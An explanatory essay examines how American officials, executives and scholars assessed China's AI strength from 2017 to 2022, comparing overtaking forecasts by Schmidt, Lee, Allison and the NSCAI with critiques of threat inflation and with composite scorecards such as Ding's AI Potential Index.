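# How strong was China in AI? Rival assessments and the charge of threat inflation, 2017–2022

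## What was the dispute about?

Between 2017 and 2022, American officials, technology executives and scholars disagreed about how strong China was in artificial intelligence (AI) and how soon, if ever, it would pass the United States. One camp, which included a former chief executive of Google, held that China would soon overtake the United States or had already done so in some fields (the overtaking claim). Others looked at the same resources (data, researchers, chips and money) and found China less capable than the first camp claimed (the overstatement critique). Some critics went further and accused the first camp of threat inflation, a term from the study of American foreign policy for presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports.

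### What goes into AI

Most of the AI in question was machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Ben Buchanan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarized the inputs in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020): "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data are the examples, such as labelled photographs of faces. Algorithms are the procedures for learning from them. Computing power, or compute, comes from processors, and the most demanding systems need AI chips, which are designed or adapted for this kind of calculation. Machine learning also requires researchers to devise the algorithms and money to pay for everything else.

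Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, used a slightly different list in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He named four drivers, which were hardware, data, research and algorithm development, and the commercial AI sector. State money enters through the commercial sector, partly via guidance funds, which put in some public capital and seek matching private capital.

The two camps weighed these inputs differently because they expected different kinds of progress. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, argued for the importance of data. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, their article in The National Interest, argues that China will win if the coming decade is mainly about putting known methods to work, because it has the most good data and the most people to clean it. The United States has the advantage if the big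 advances come from new breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning (the layered neural networks behind most recent progress).

Buchanan thought this way of measuring AI strength left out the most important factor, compute. In CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (2020), he argued that policy debates focused mostly on data and algorithms and paid too little attention to compute. The United States and its allies led in advanced electronics, which he said gave them a structural advantage over countries rich in data but behind in chip manufacturing.

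So much of the dispute was about how much weight each factor deserved. Two analysts could accept the same count of Chinese internet users and the same list of missing chip factories and still name different winners. Buchanan later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that his belief that compute was central had been a hypothesis he could not prove to anyone in 2021, and that it had since come true. He is a party to the dispute, but his admission shows that reasonable people could not settle the question at the time by pointing to results.

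### The 2017 plan

Much of the American alarm started from one Chinese document. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Four China specialists had published an English translation by 1 August, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) reproduces. The State Council divided the work into three stages and set minimum figures for the AI industry in each. The dollar values are Ding's.

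| By | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion ($1.5 trillion) |

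These are targets for output. Some English-language reports translated the Chinese term as "market size" or "industry scale", but Ding considered "gross output" more precise. Gross output is everything an industry sells, both to final customers and to other industries, so it counts some things twice. For example, the total includes both a chip maker's sale to a server maker and the sale of the finished server containing that chip.

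The State Council did not promise to spend these sums. The plan's section on resources gives no total. It directs officials to use existing funds and to attract companies, venture investors and other private capital, under a heading that describes the financing as guided by the state and dominated by the market. The misreading began within a day, when Pachal (2017), in the Mashable article *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, wrote that China was willing to bet $150 billion, under a headline about "spending tons of money". Pachal's next sentence correctly gave $150 billion as the size of the domestic industry that Beijing wanted by 2030. By comparison, Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated with low to moderate confidence that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. They were more confident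 that it was not spending tens of billions a year.

The targets were ambitious. Ding cited a market-research estimate that China's AI industry had a gross output of about RMB 10 billion in 2016 and would reach about RMB 15 billion in 2017, so the 2020 goal meant a tenfold rise in three years. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), the industry minister put the core AI industry at more than RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, three times the target for that year and above the 2030 target.

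That result is hard to interpret because the line between "core" and related industries is, as Ding put it, fuzzy. Based on another Chinese plan, he suggested that the core might mean general-purpose work such as basic algorithms, chips and computer vision, and exclude smart vehicles and smart robots. A research institute under the industry ministry published the same total of RMB 1.2 trillion in August 2026, and Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports that the institute attributed 55 percent of the industry chain to applications. A count that includes so much applied business may well be broader than what the planners meant in 2017. The size of an industry also doesn't show how good its best technology is.

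American readers could find support for either view in the plan. In it, the State Council wrote that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents, but also that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too little top talent to meet demand. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, misstated the plan's timetable, saying China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025. The State Council's goal for 2025 was a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications", with general leadership to follow by 2030.

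Chinese AI development began before the plan. Private companies were working on it before policy support came, as CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) points out, and Ding found that local governments and ministries were already pursuing their own plans, sometimes in competition with one another.

### Four questions in one

In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Andrew Imbrie, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai began by asking who was leading in AI, how to measure leadership and which advantages mattered most, and warned that none of these questions had an easy answer. In the wider debate, people often conflated four things that need separate evidence.

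A country's level of capability is how good its AI is now, and its rate of growth is how fast that AI is improving. If a country is far behind but gaining quickly, the date when it would overtake the leader depends heavily on whether its pace lasts, and the growth rates of 2017 came from a small base. Even a modest error about growth can move the forecast by most of a decade. Suppose China had half the American capability on some measure and improved by 30 percent a year, against 20 percent for the United States. It would catch up in about nine years, but if it improved by only 25 percent a year, it would take about seventeen.

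Strength in research is also distinct from strength in use. A country may invent little and still put AI into more factories, hospitals and police stations than any other. Allison and Schmidt (2020) kept to this distinction in the body of *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, where they warned of China overtaking the United States "in applying AI in the decade ahead". The title suggests a much broader claim about supremacy, which would be wrong if China fell behind in research, even if the forecast about use proved right. Beijing has since emphasised use. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a policy for 2025 to 2035, calls for faster adoption in nearly every industry.

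Military strength is also distinct from commercial strength, though American officials had a reason for linking them. At the *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland argued that commercial products were increasingly the leading edge of military technology. On this view, China's policy of military-civil fusion, which ties companies and universities to the armed forces, would turn civilian progress into military power. The 2017 plan has a section on this policy, with instructions to use AI in command, decision-making and defence equipment. Those instructions are evidence of intent, but the size of the commercial industry cannot show whether civilian technology actually reached the armed forces, or whether a good shopping or face-recognition system helps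 an army much.

### The two positions at their strongest

The claim that China could overtake the United States in AI started from the view that the basic methods were already public and the contest was now to build them into products. In that contest, proponents argued, China had a huge home market, abundant data, a growing corps of engineers, aggressive private companies and a government that had made AI a national priority with target dates. They thought China was improving so fast that its current capability understated its strength, and that military-civil fusion would bring commercial gains to the armed forces. Some people in the American military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at China's 2017 plan, and proponents considered such complacency dangerous because a lead in so general a technology might be hard to win back. They therefore wanted to warn the country before the evidence was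 complete. If the warning proved too gloomy, the United States would have spent more than it needed to on research and education, but without one it might lose its economic and military edge.

Critics who thought China's AI strength was overstated began with the inputs that are hardest to acquire. The most capable systems need advanced chips, and China depended on the United States and its allies for these. Its researchers were capable but, in Ding's assessment, still lacked fundamental innovation, and a follower that gains quickly by adopting known methods has to start inventing once it nears the frontier. Chinese data came largely from a closed domestic market, and the rules that kept foreign rivals out also made it harder for Chinese companies to pool data across borders. Counts of papers, patents and users measured only volume, and China's target for 2030 was an aspiration. China's own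 planners had listed most of these weaknesses in 2017. The critics could grant that China was the second power in AI and improving. They objected that policy built on an imagined equal or superior would misdirect money and provoke needless conflict, and might lead Washington to overlook its own strengths.

### What counts as threat inflation

Accusing someone of threat inflation means criticising how they argued, so the charge needs its own standard. Finding that their forecast about China was too high shows only that they made an error.

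The scholarly definitions of threat inflation come from the debate over the Iraq war. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) asked how the Bush administration had persuaded most Americans that Iraq was an extreme and immediate threat when the information to refute nearly all of its claims was available before the war. Threat assessments always involve some ambiguity, and Kaufmann allowed for ordinary caution. He defined inflation by any of four signs: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; consistent worst-case assertions about matters with little logical connection; double standards in weighing intelligence that favor the worst case; or circular logic. As an example of circular logic, he said that officials inferred Saddam Hussein's weapons from his hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

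Thrall and Cramer, who edited a 2009 collection on the subject, defined threat inflation more briefly as an effort by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". The word "effort" implies purpose. Kaufmann's criteria are easier to apply to the AI debate because a reader can check them against published statements and the evidence available at the time, without knowing anyone's motives. People can also exaggerate just as badly when they sincerely believe what they say. Both definitions are difficult to apply because they rely on a disinterested expert, and some of the people who knew AI best had careers or investments in the companies that stood to gain or lose from the policy.

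Four tests for statements about Chinese AI follow from this literature:

1. Does the claim exceed the evidence? Kaufmann's point about circular logic belongs here too. A writer who infers China's ability from its ambition, and then cites the ability to show how serious the ambition is, has added no evidence.
2. Is the worst case presented as the likely case? "China could pass us if we stand still" is a warning with a condition attached. "China will pass us" is a forecast, and needs more support.
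3. Does the writer ignore contrary evidence? The relevant evidence is what was within reach at the time, such as the list of gaps in the 2017 plan.
4. Does the writer hold the two countries to different standards? One way to do so is to count state-backed venture funds as Chinese AI spending and only research grants as American.

The last test adapts an idea from Kaufmann, who was writing about the selective treatment of intelligence reports, not comparisons between countries. All four tests concern what a careful person could have known when the statement was made. Whether a forecast came true does not settle whether it was made carefully, so the later record of Chinese AI is strong evidence about who was right but weaker evidence about who argued fairly. Critics can be judged in the same way. Someone who saw China's shortage of chips in 2019 and declared the gap permanent also went beyond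 the evidence.

In the Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022), Michael Swaine applied the idea of inflation to China's armed forces. He treated a military threat as a combination of the capacity and the willingness to do harm, and argued that exaggerating the danger from China could be at least as damaging as underestimating it. Counts of data, researchers, papers and chips help in judging China's capacity in AI, but they are almost no help in judging what Beijing would do with it.

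## Who said China would overtake the United States, and why?

Seven prominent statements between November 2017 and September 2022 made the overtaking claim, some much more strongly than others. The mildest was only that China was catching up, while others gave a date by which it would lead. One former official said the contest was already over, then denied four days later that he had said so.

The statements also come from a small circle. Schmidt gave a speech in 2017, co-wrote an essay with Allison, chaired the groups that published reports in March 2021 and September 2022, and reviewed a Harvard paper that Allison and others wrote between those reports. Allison drew on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Counting these as seven separate assessments would overstate how many people had reached the conclusion independently.

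### Schmidt's 2017 speech

In November 2017 Schmidt was chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and headed an outside board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. At a CNAS summit, he said he had read China's new AI plan and summarized it as saying that China would catch up by 2020, "be better than us" by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented this as his own forecast. But the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he immediately attributed the claims to the Chinese government. His paraphrase was also loose, since the plan's goal for 2025 was narrower. A month later, the CNAS commentary that misdated the plan opened with this speech.

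Schmidt gave his real forecast when an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. He offered no probability, but he assumed that the American lead would last through that period while China caught up extremely quickly, so that the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly" by about 2022. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

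His evidence was mostly about people. Chinese programmers won many of the top places in international coding contests, and when Google's AlphaGo program played the world's best Go player at Wuzhen that spring, China's leading computer scientists all came to watch. These examples were a fair answer to anyone who thought China could only copy, but they didn't measure any Chinese AI system. Much of the rest of his case was about American failings: the United States had no national AI strategy, the White House wanted to cut research funding, and immigration rules kept out gifted scientists from countries such as Iran.

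### Lee's argument from implementation

Kai-Fu Lee had trained in AI at Carnegie Mellon and run Google's Chinese business before he became a venture capitalist in China. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) he went further than Schmidt and predicted that China would soon surpass the United States. A review in Fortune (2018), Lee's remarks in Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race to Implement* (2018) and a summary of the book, Consultant's Mind's *AI Superpowers* (2020), give the steps of his argument:

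1. Researchers have already made the great discovery, deep learning. AI has passed from an age of discovery into an age of implementation, in which the gains come from putting known methods to use.
2. Implementation needs large numbers of competent engineers. A few geniuses no longer decide the outcome.
3. When everyone has the same methods and adequate engineers, whoever has the most data builds the best products.
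4. China has the most data, because it has 1.4 billion people who do much of their daily business on mobile phones. It also has thousands of scientists and entrepreneurs looking for applications.
5. China will therefore implement AI faster and better than the United States, and overtake it.

In an essay for Fortune (2018), Lee explained why users matter and divided AI applications into four waves. The first wave, internet AI, learns from what people do online. Each time people click on an item or scroll past it, they unintentionally label an example, and a company can train its software on millions of these choices. More users produce more labelled examples, which should improve the product and attract more users. The second wave, business AI, learns from records that companies already keep, such as customer purchases. A large population of phone users helps less directly in the later waves.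 According to the investment firm Bowery Capital, Lee's book rated the two countries on each wave over a five-year period, so his comparison was more detailed than the headline prediction.

The argument depends on its first step. Lee told Fortune's conference that the race was about "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better", which is true only if nobody soon invents something as important as deep learning. If somebody does, exceptional researchers matter again and the second step fails. The third may fail too, because a new method can change which data are useful or how much is needed. Schmidt's speech unwittingly gave an example, a Go program that learned the game "from zero" in seven days. Such a program produces its own training examples by playing against itself, so a large archive of human games gives its owner little advantage.

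Lee's central premise was a forecast about the future of research, which counts of phones or engineers could not support. Whether China's data gave it an advantage is a separate question. Lee was more measured in a 2020 interview with Project Syndicate. He described an American-Chinese "duopoly", with China rapidly catching up in research, and said China was on course to become a major AI power.

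### Allison and Schmidt set a date

Allison first published his essay in The National Interest, writing in the first person and describing his collaborator only as a prominent leader in the technology industry. Schmidt's name appears beside his on the August 2020 version, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. By then Schmidt was chairing a government commission on AI. Their best judgement was that on the current trajectory the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that "China will then catch up and pass us quickly thereafter", which would put China ahead soon after 2025.

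They also claimed that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications, and in many cases the "undisputed No. 1". They grouped their evidence under six headings: products, financial markets, research papers and patents, international competitions, talent, and national operating environments (laws, public attitudes and government support).

Some of this evidence bears directly on AI. Chinese teams took the first five places in a 2018 international face-recognition competition, and iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, regularly beat teams from Google, Microsoft and MIT in English. Other evidence is only loosely related. Allison and Schmidt compared WeChat Pay's 900 million Chinese users with Apple Pay's 22 million American users, but most Americans had credit cards and little reason to switch. Allison and Schmidt point out that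 a payment app can collect valuable data, but its popularity is weak evidence of the quality of the AI behind it. Huawei's share of the market for 5G telephone equipment is also weak evidence of the quality of its AI.

Allison and Schmidt repeated an unnamed venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese face-recognition companies had a million times more images than their American counterparts. The figure is hard to believe, because even if the American companies had only a million images between them, the Chinese total would be a trillion, or about 700 for every person in China. The estimate may have included frames of video, but Allison and Schmidt did not explain it.

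They adopted Lee's distinction between implementation and discovery, but turned his premise into a condition, writing that China would have the advantage "to the extent that" the coming decade was one of implementation. This was more careful than Lee's version, but the essay's forecast that China would overtake the United States soon after 2025 still assumed the condition would hold.

They also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for the next decade, but thought this would not stop China from passing it in AI because, in their words, "brain power matters more than computing power". Buchanan was arguing almost the reverse at the same time. Both sides accepted that America was ahead in chips, but they disagreed about how much chips mattered.

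### What the National Security Commission wrote

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work was vice chair, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The commissioners approved their final report in March 2021.

The best-known statement that China could overtake the United States is in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report Executive Summary*, which said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". In a later chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commission noted that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but said the gap was closing quickly. It gave China "a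 reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade, without putting a number on that chance. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, described China as a peer in many areas and the leader in some applications.

Work explained the reasoning at a Pentagon press conference the next month, which Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* (2021) covers. The commission divided AI into six layers, called the AI stack, and asked which country was ahead in each. It favoured the United States in these three:

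- **Talent**, because the best people in the world still wanted to come to America, though poor immigration policy could change that.
- **Hardware**, where the West as a whole led. Work warned that China would gain the advantage at once if it took control of Taiwan and its chip factories.
- **Algorithms**, where he thought China could catch up in five to ten years.

It favoured China in the other three:

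- **Data**, because China had a lot and fewer privacy restrictions.
- **Applications**, because China was a little ahead in putting them into use on a large scale.
- **Integration**, because China had a coherent strategy for bringing the layers together.

Work gave each country the lead in three of the six layers, but he said the commission judged the United States ahead overall because talent, hardware and algorithms were so central. His case for a Chinese lead in integration was the weakest of the six. He cited China's strategy and organisation, which show what Beijing intended, and gave no example of Chinese systems that worked together better than American ones.

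The commission's position was that America led, that China was gaining, and that China might pass it within ten years if nothing changed. Press accounts were often blunter. The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) kept a condition but changed "surpass" to "dominate" and presented a possibility as a certainty, although the article quoted the original sentence in full. Tech Monitor reported that the United States was losing ground, which is a fair summary. Seven months later, The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* stretched the commission's findings much further, describing them as broadly in line with the view that America had already lost.

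The commissioners were partly responsible for this. They were asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars, and they surrounded their conditional forecast with much less guarded language, including the statement that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". A journalist looking for the main message of a 750-page report could reasonably take it from that language.

### "Already over": Nicolas Chaillan

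The former official in that War Zone article was Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force. He resigned in September 2021 with an open letter about the Pentagon's slowness and its habit of putting inexperienced officers in charge of large computing projects. In October he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". He continued, "Right now, it's already a done deal; it is already over in my opinion." He did not explain how his claim about the late 2030s fit with his claim that the contest was already over in 2021.

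Reporters exaggerated both his position and his claim. Insurance Journal (2021) called him the Pentagon's first chief software officer, and DW's headline, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), could lead readers to think he was a former defence secretary.

Chaillan's reasons were almost all about the United States. He called the cyber defences of some government departments "kindergarten level", complained that Google would not work with the Pentagon while Chinese companies served their government, and said that debates over ethics were slowing America down. He knew first-hand how the Air Force bought and ran software, but he said little about China beyond its larger, hard-working population and its companies' closeness to the state, which is weak support for a claim that the contest was over.

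Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, replied that it was "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI. In his answer to Iyer, which The War Zone added to its article on 14 October, Chaillan wrote, "I never said we lost the AI war." He insisted he had said that America would lose if it didn't wake up. That is hard to reconcile with the words the Financial Times had printed, but it matches his resignation letter, which said the United States could not compete with so large a population unless it became smarter and more efficient. His settled view was probably that America would lose unless it changed, though people went on quoting "a done deal".

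### The same case in December 2021

Two months later, *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021) quoted "already a done deal" in its section on AI without mentioning Chaillan's denial. The paper compared China and the United States in six technologies, and said China was already first in some races and on course to overtake the United States in others within the next decade. For AI, it repeated the phrase "full-spectrum peer competitor" and credited it to Schmidt, although the phrase had appeared in Allison's own essay in *The National Interest*. It listed Schmidt, Lee and the NSCAI among its key sources.

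Much of the evidence updates figures from the 2020 essay, and some of the indicators had moved towards China. Chinese consumers now spent $150 through mobile payments for every dollar Americans spent, up from $50. But the number of Chinese companies among the world's twenty most valuable internet firms had fallen from nine to seven, and the number among the top ten AI start-ups had fallen from five to three. The paper repeated the essay's sentence "Financial markets reflect these realities" with the new numbers and did not mention the change.

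They also kept the claim that Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018. The article they cited dates from February 2018 and, judging by its title, covers 2017, so they were using its figure to support a judgement about the state of the race at the end of 2021.

Allison and colleagues did add some useful qualifications. In a footnote, they conceded that the United States was far ahead in best-paper awards at major AI conferences, which they treated as a sign of breakthrough work. The 2020 essay had given America the advantage if the decade brought breakthroughs like deep learning, and they now broadened this to breakthroughs in "algorithms and hardware". They did not say whether the decade was likely to bring them.

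### Schmidt's next group, September 2022

When the NSCAI's mandate ended, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which took on several of the commission's leaders and staff. SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) judged that the United States had "a small lead with China catching up quickly across the AI stack". It called this an initial assessment and acknowledged that others saw the balance differently. It identified 2025 to 2030 as the critical window and called a scenario in which America lost the wider technology contest "plausible".

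In that scenario, which the staff described at length, China annexes Taiwan, cuts off the supply of advanced chips and rare earths, and controls the digital networks of much of the world, while the United States falls into a depression. The scenario illustrates what losing might mean but is not evidence that losing was likely. The report's introduction offers only brief evidence about AI in particular. The staff recalled that 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo defeat their champion, and noted that Washington had no national plan comparable to Beijing's until the NSCAI wrote one four years later. They also cited almost $250 billion of Chinese spending in 2019, but that figure covers industrial policy of every kind.

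As with the NSCAI, the warning became stronger as others repeated it. In its press release, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) warned that the United States "could lose" without dramatic action. In a newspaper column, *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*, Ignatius wrote that the report showed America losing the race to develop AI. He had some support for this from Mac Thornberry, one of the project's advisers, who told him, "If we continue on the current path, we lose." But Ignatius also wrote that such scenarios might overstate China's advantage. The project's preface, signed by Schmidt and his chief executive, mentions America's "long history of misguided anxiety" about competing with centrally planned states.

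### How strong were the claims?

| Date | Who | Claim about China in AI | By when | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt | Possibly level with the United States | About 2022 | Catching up |
| 2018 | Lee | Ahead, by implementing faster | "Soon" | Will lead |
| Aug 2020 | Allison and Schmidt | Passes the United States on the current trajectory | Soon after 2025 | Will lead by a date |
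| Mar 2021 | NSCAI | Behind, but able to pass if trends do not change | About 2031 | Catching up, might lead |
| Oct 2021 | Chaillan | Has won | Already | Lost (denied four days later) |
| Dec 2021 | Allison and colleagues | A peer, with the advantage if implementation matters most | About 2031 | Will lead, on a condition |
| Sept 2022 | SCSP | Slightly behind and closing quickly | 2025–2030 | Catching up |

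The claims did not grow steadily stronger over the period. The NSCAI and the SCSP, which consulted most widely, were also among the most cautious. Chaillan made by far the strongest claim, with the least evidence about China to support it.

Most of these forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. Someone who predicts that China will lead unless America acts can credit American action if it doesn't. Only Lee and the 2020 essay came close to a plain, testable prediction, and even Allison and Schmidt said that America could still win if it mobilised.

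### Schmidt changes his mind

Schmidt changed his forecast several times. In 2017 he thought the two countries might be level by 2022. In a New York Times article of February 2020, which Allison and colleagues quote, he wrote that unless trends changed, America would face a rival with better research and stronger computing infrastructure "in the 2030s". In the essay he wrote with Allison that August, he expected China to overtake the United States in the second half of the 2020s. In September 2022, the year by which he had first thought the two might be level, his own project still found a small American lead.

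At a November 2024 forum at Harvard's Institute of Politics, moderated by Allison, Schmidt said that the United States was falling behind China in the race to develop more powerful AI. The Harvard Crimson noted that he had said at an October appearance there that America was leading. He told Allison that the next edition of his book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area".

His reasons had changed as well. In 2020 he and Allison had based their case for China's lead on its data, applications and number of graduates. At Harvard he still mentioned data and engineers but stressed electric power, state subsidies and, above all, chips. American officials and experts had expected to hold China back by cutting off advanced processors, he said, and "it worked for a while", but Chinese companies "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". His view of what the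 winner would gain had also changed. According to the Crimson, he said that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses human abilities, would gain a profound advantage, and that a lead of even a few months could grow.

This is very different from Lee's argument. Lee argued that China would win because the age of discovery was over, and in 2020 Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to win if that age was not over. By 2024 Schmidt was describing a race to invent, decided largely by computing power, and he thought China was winning that race too.

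## What did overall scorecards show, and can they be trusted?

Allison and Schmidt chose their evidence item by item, and a reader who distrusted their choices had no easy way to check them. Other analysts built composite indexes, which combine many indicators of AI strength into one score per country. All the scorecards described below put the United States first, but they disagree widely about the size of its lead. Much of that disagreement comes from how they were built.

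### How a composite index works

The analyst first chooses indicators. Some things, such as the data available for training, are hard to observe, so the analyst picks a proxy, a number that should rise and fall with the thing itself. Since nobody can add dollars to research papers, the next step is to put everything on a common scale. One way is to use each country's share of the world total. Another, min-max scaling, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and spaces the rest in between. The analyst then gives each indicator a weight and takes the average. If x is a country's scaled value on an indicator and w is the weight of that indicator, then

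score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

When a scorecard adds up its indicators, a high value on one makes up for a low value on any other. A country with vast amounts of data and no chips could score the same as a country with a moderate supply of both, even though it might be unable to train any models.

### Ding's AI Potential Index

In his March 2018 report, Ding built an index meant to approximate a country's share of the world's AI capability, where a score of 100 would mean complete control of the technology. He averaged the proxies within each of his four drivers, then weighted the drivers equally.

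| Driver | Proxy (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Financing of firms making FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | *Average* | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at AAAI, a large AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
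| | *Average* | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | *Average* | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

Ding concluded that China had about half the AI capability of the United States and trailed in every driver except data. He called this a first-cut estimate and thought the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers.

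His table contains enough detail for anyone to redo the sum with different choices:

| Version | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's equal weights | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| Data counts double | 17.7 | 27.1 | 65% |
| Hardware counts double | 14.9 | 35.3 | 42% |
| Supercomputers as the only hardware proxy | 23.6 | 29.4 | 80% |
| Geometric mean of the drivers | 15.0 | 25.0 | 60% |

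Doubling the weight of data narrows the gap but leaves America well ahead. To bring the two countries level, data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers. (Ding wrote "over four times", which is true but understates his result. He multiplied data by 2.29 and divided everything else by 2.29, for a combined factor of 5.2.) Ding ran this test because Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, had argued that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses. Such an index is best used to show how extreme a view of data's importance someone must hold to rate the two countries equal, since it can't measure how important data actually is.

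The choice of proxy affected China's score more than the weights did. Ding noted in his report that China had 31.8 percent of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2017 and the United States 33.6 percent, but he left this out of the index. If supercomputers replace his two hardware proxies, China's score rises to four-fifths of the American one. He had a good reason to leave them out, since ordinary supercomputers were of doubtful use for AI. But one of the proxies he did use, FPGA financing, reflects the money raised by just two companies in each country, and he considered a different chip, the graphics processor, the best for training AI.

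The data driver has even weaker support. Ding wanted to use each country's share of the world's data but could find figures only for China, so he used the number of mobile phone users instead. The American figure, 416.7 million, is larger than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. This count is the driver's only proxy, so it makes up a quarter of the index.

Averaging protects the result from some errors. Ding found two estimates of Chinese companies' share of global investment in AI companies, 6.6 percent and 33 percent. He used the lower one, but the higher one would have raised China's score only from 17 to 19.

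### The Center for Data Innovation's scorecards

A year later the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a larger comparison that included the European Union. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, used 30 indicators in six categories, worth 100 points in all. They divided each indicator's points among China, the United States and the EU in proportion to their results. In Castro and McLaughlin's (2021) update, for example, China had 214 of the top 500 supercomputers, the United States 113 and the EU 91, so China received 1.02 of the 2 points available. Where comparable figures didn't exist, the analysts ranked the three and gave first place half the points, however narrow the lead.

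| Category | Points available | China 2019 | China 2021 | US 2019 | US 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Research | 15 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Development (firms, funding, patents) | 25 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| **Total** | 100 | **32.3** | **32.0** | **44.2** | **44.6** |

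The EU scored 23.5 and then 23.3. China led in adoption and data both times, and the United States led in the other four categories.

Much of China's lead in adoption comes from how Castro and colleagues used a 2018 survey, in which 32 percent of Chinese firms and 22 percent of American firms said they were adopting AI. They converted these percentages into numbers of workers, which gave China 252 million people in firms adopting AI. That is 32 percent of the entire Chinese labour force, including farm workers. On the survey percentages alone, China's adoption score falls from 7.7 to 4.7 and the American score rises from 1.0 to 2.9.

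The survey's Chinese results were also oddly uniform across industries. The share of firms using or testing AI differed by no more than 6 percentage points between industries in China, compared with up to 32 in the United States. Castro and colleagues suggested that enthusiasm for AI had spread through Chinese culture. Another possible explanation is that Chinese managers in every industry knew which answer was expected.

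Other indicators favoured the United States. One was the number of highly cited AI patents since 1960, which was 28,031 for the United States and 691 for China. Because that count covers six decades, it is a poor measure of which country was stronger in 2019.

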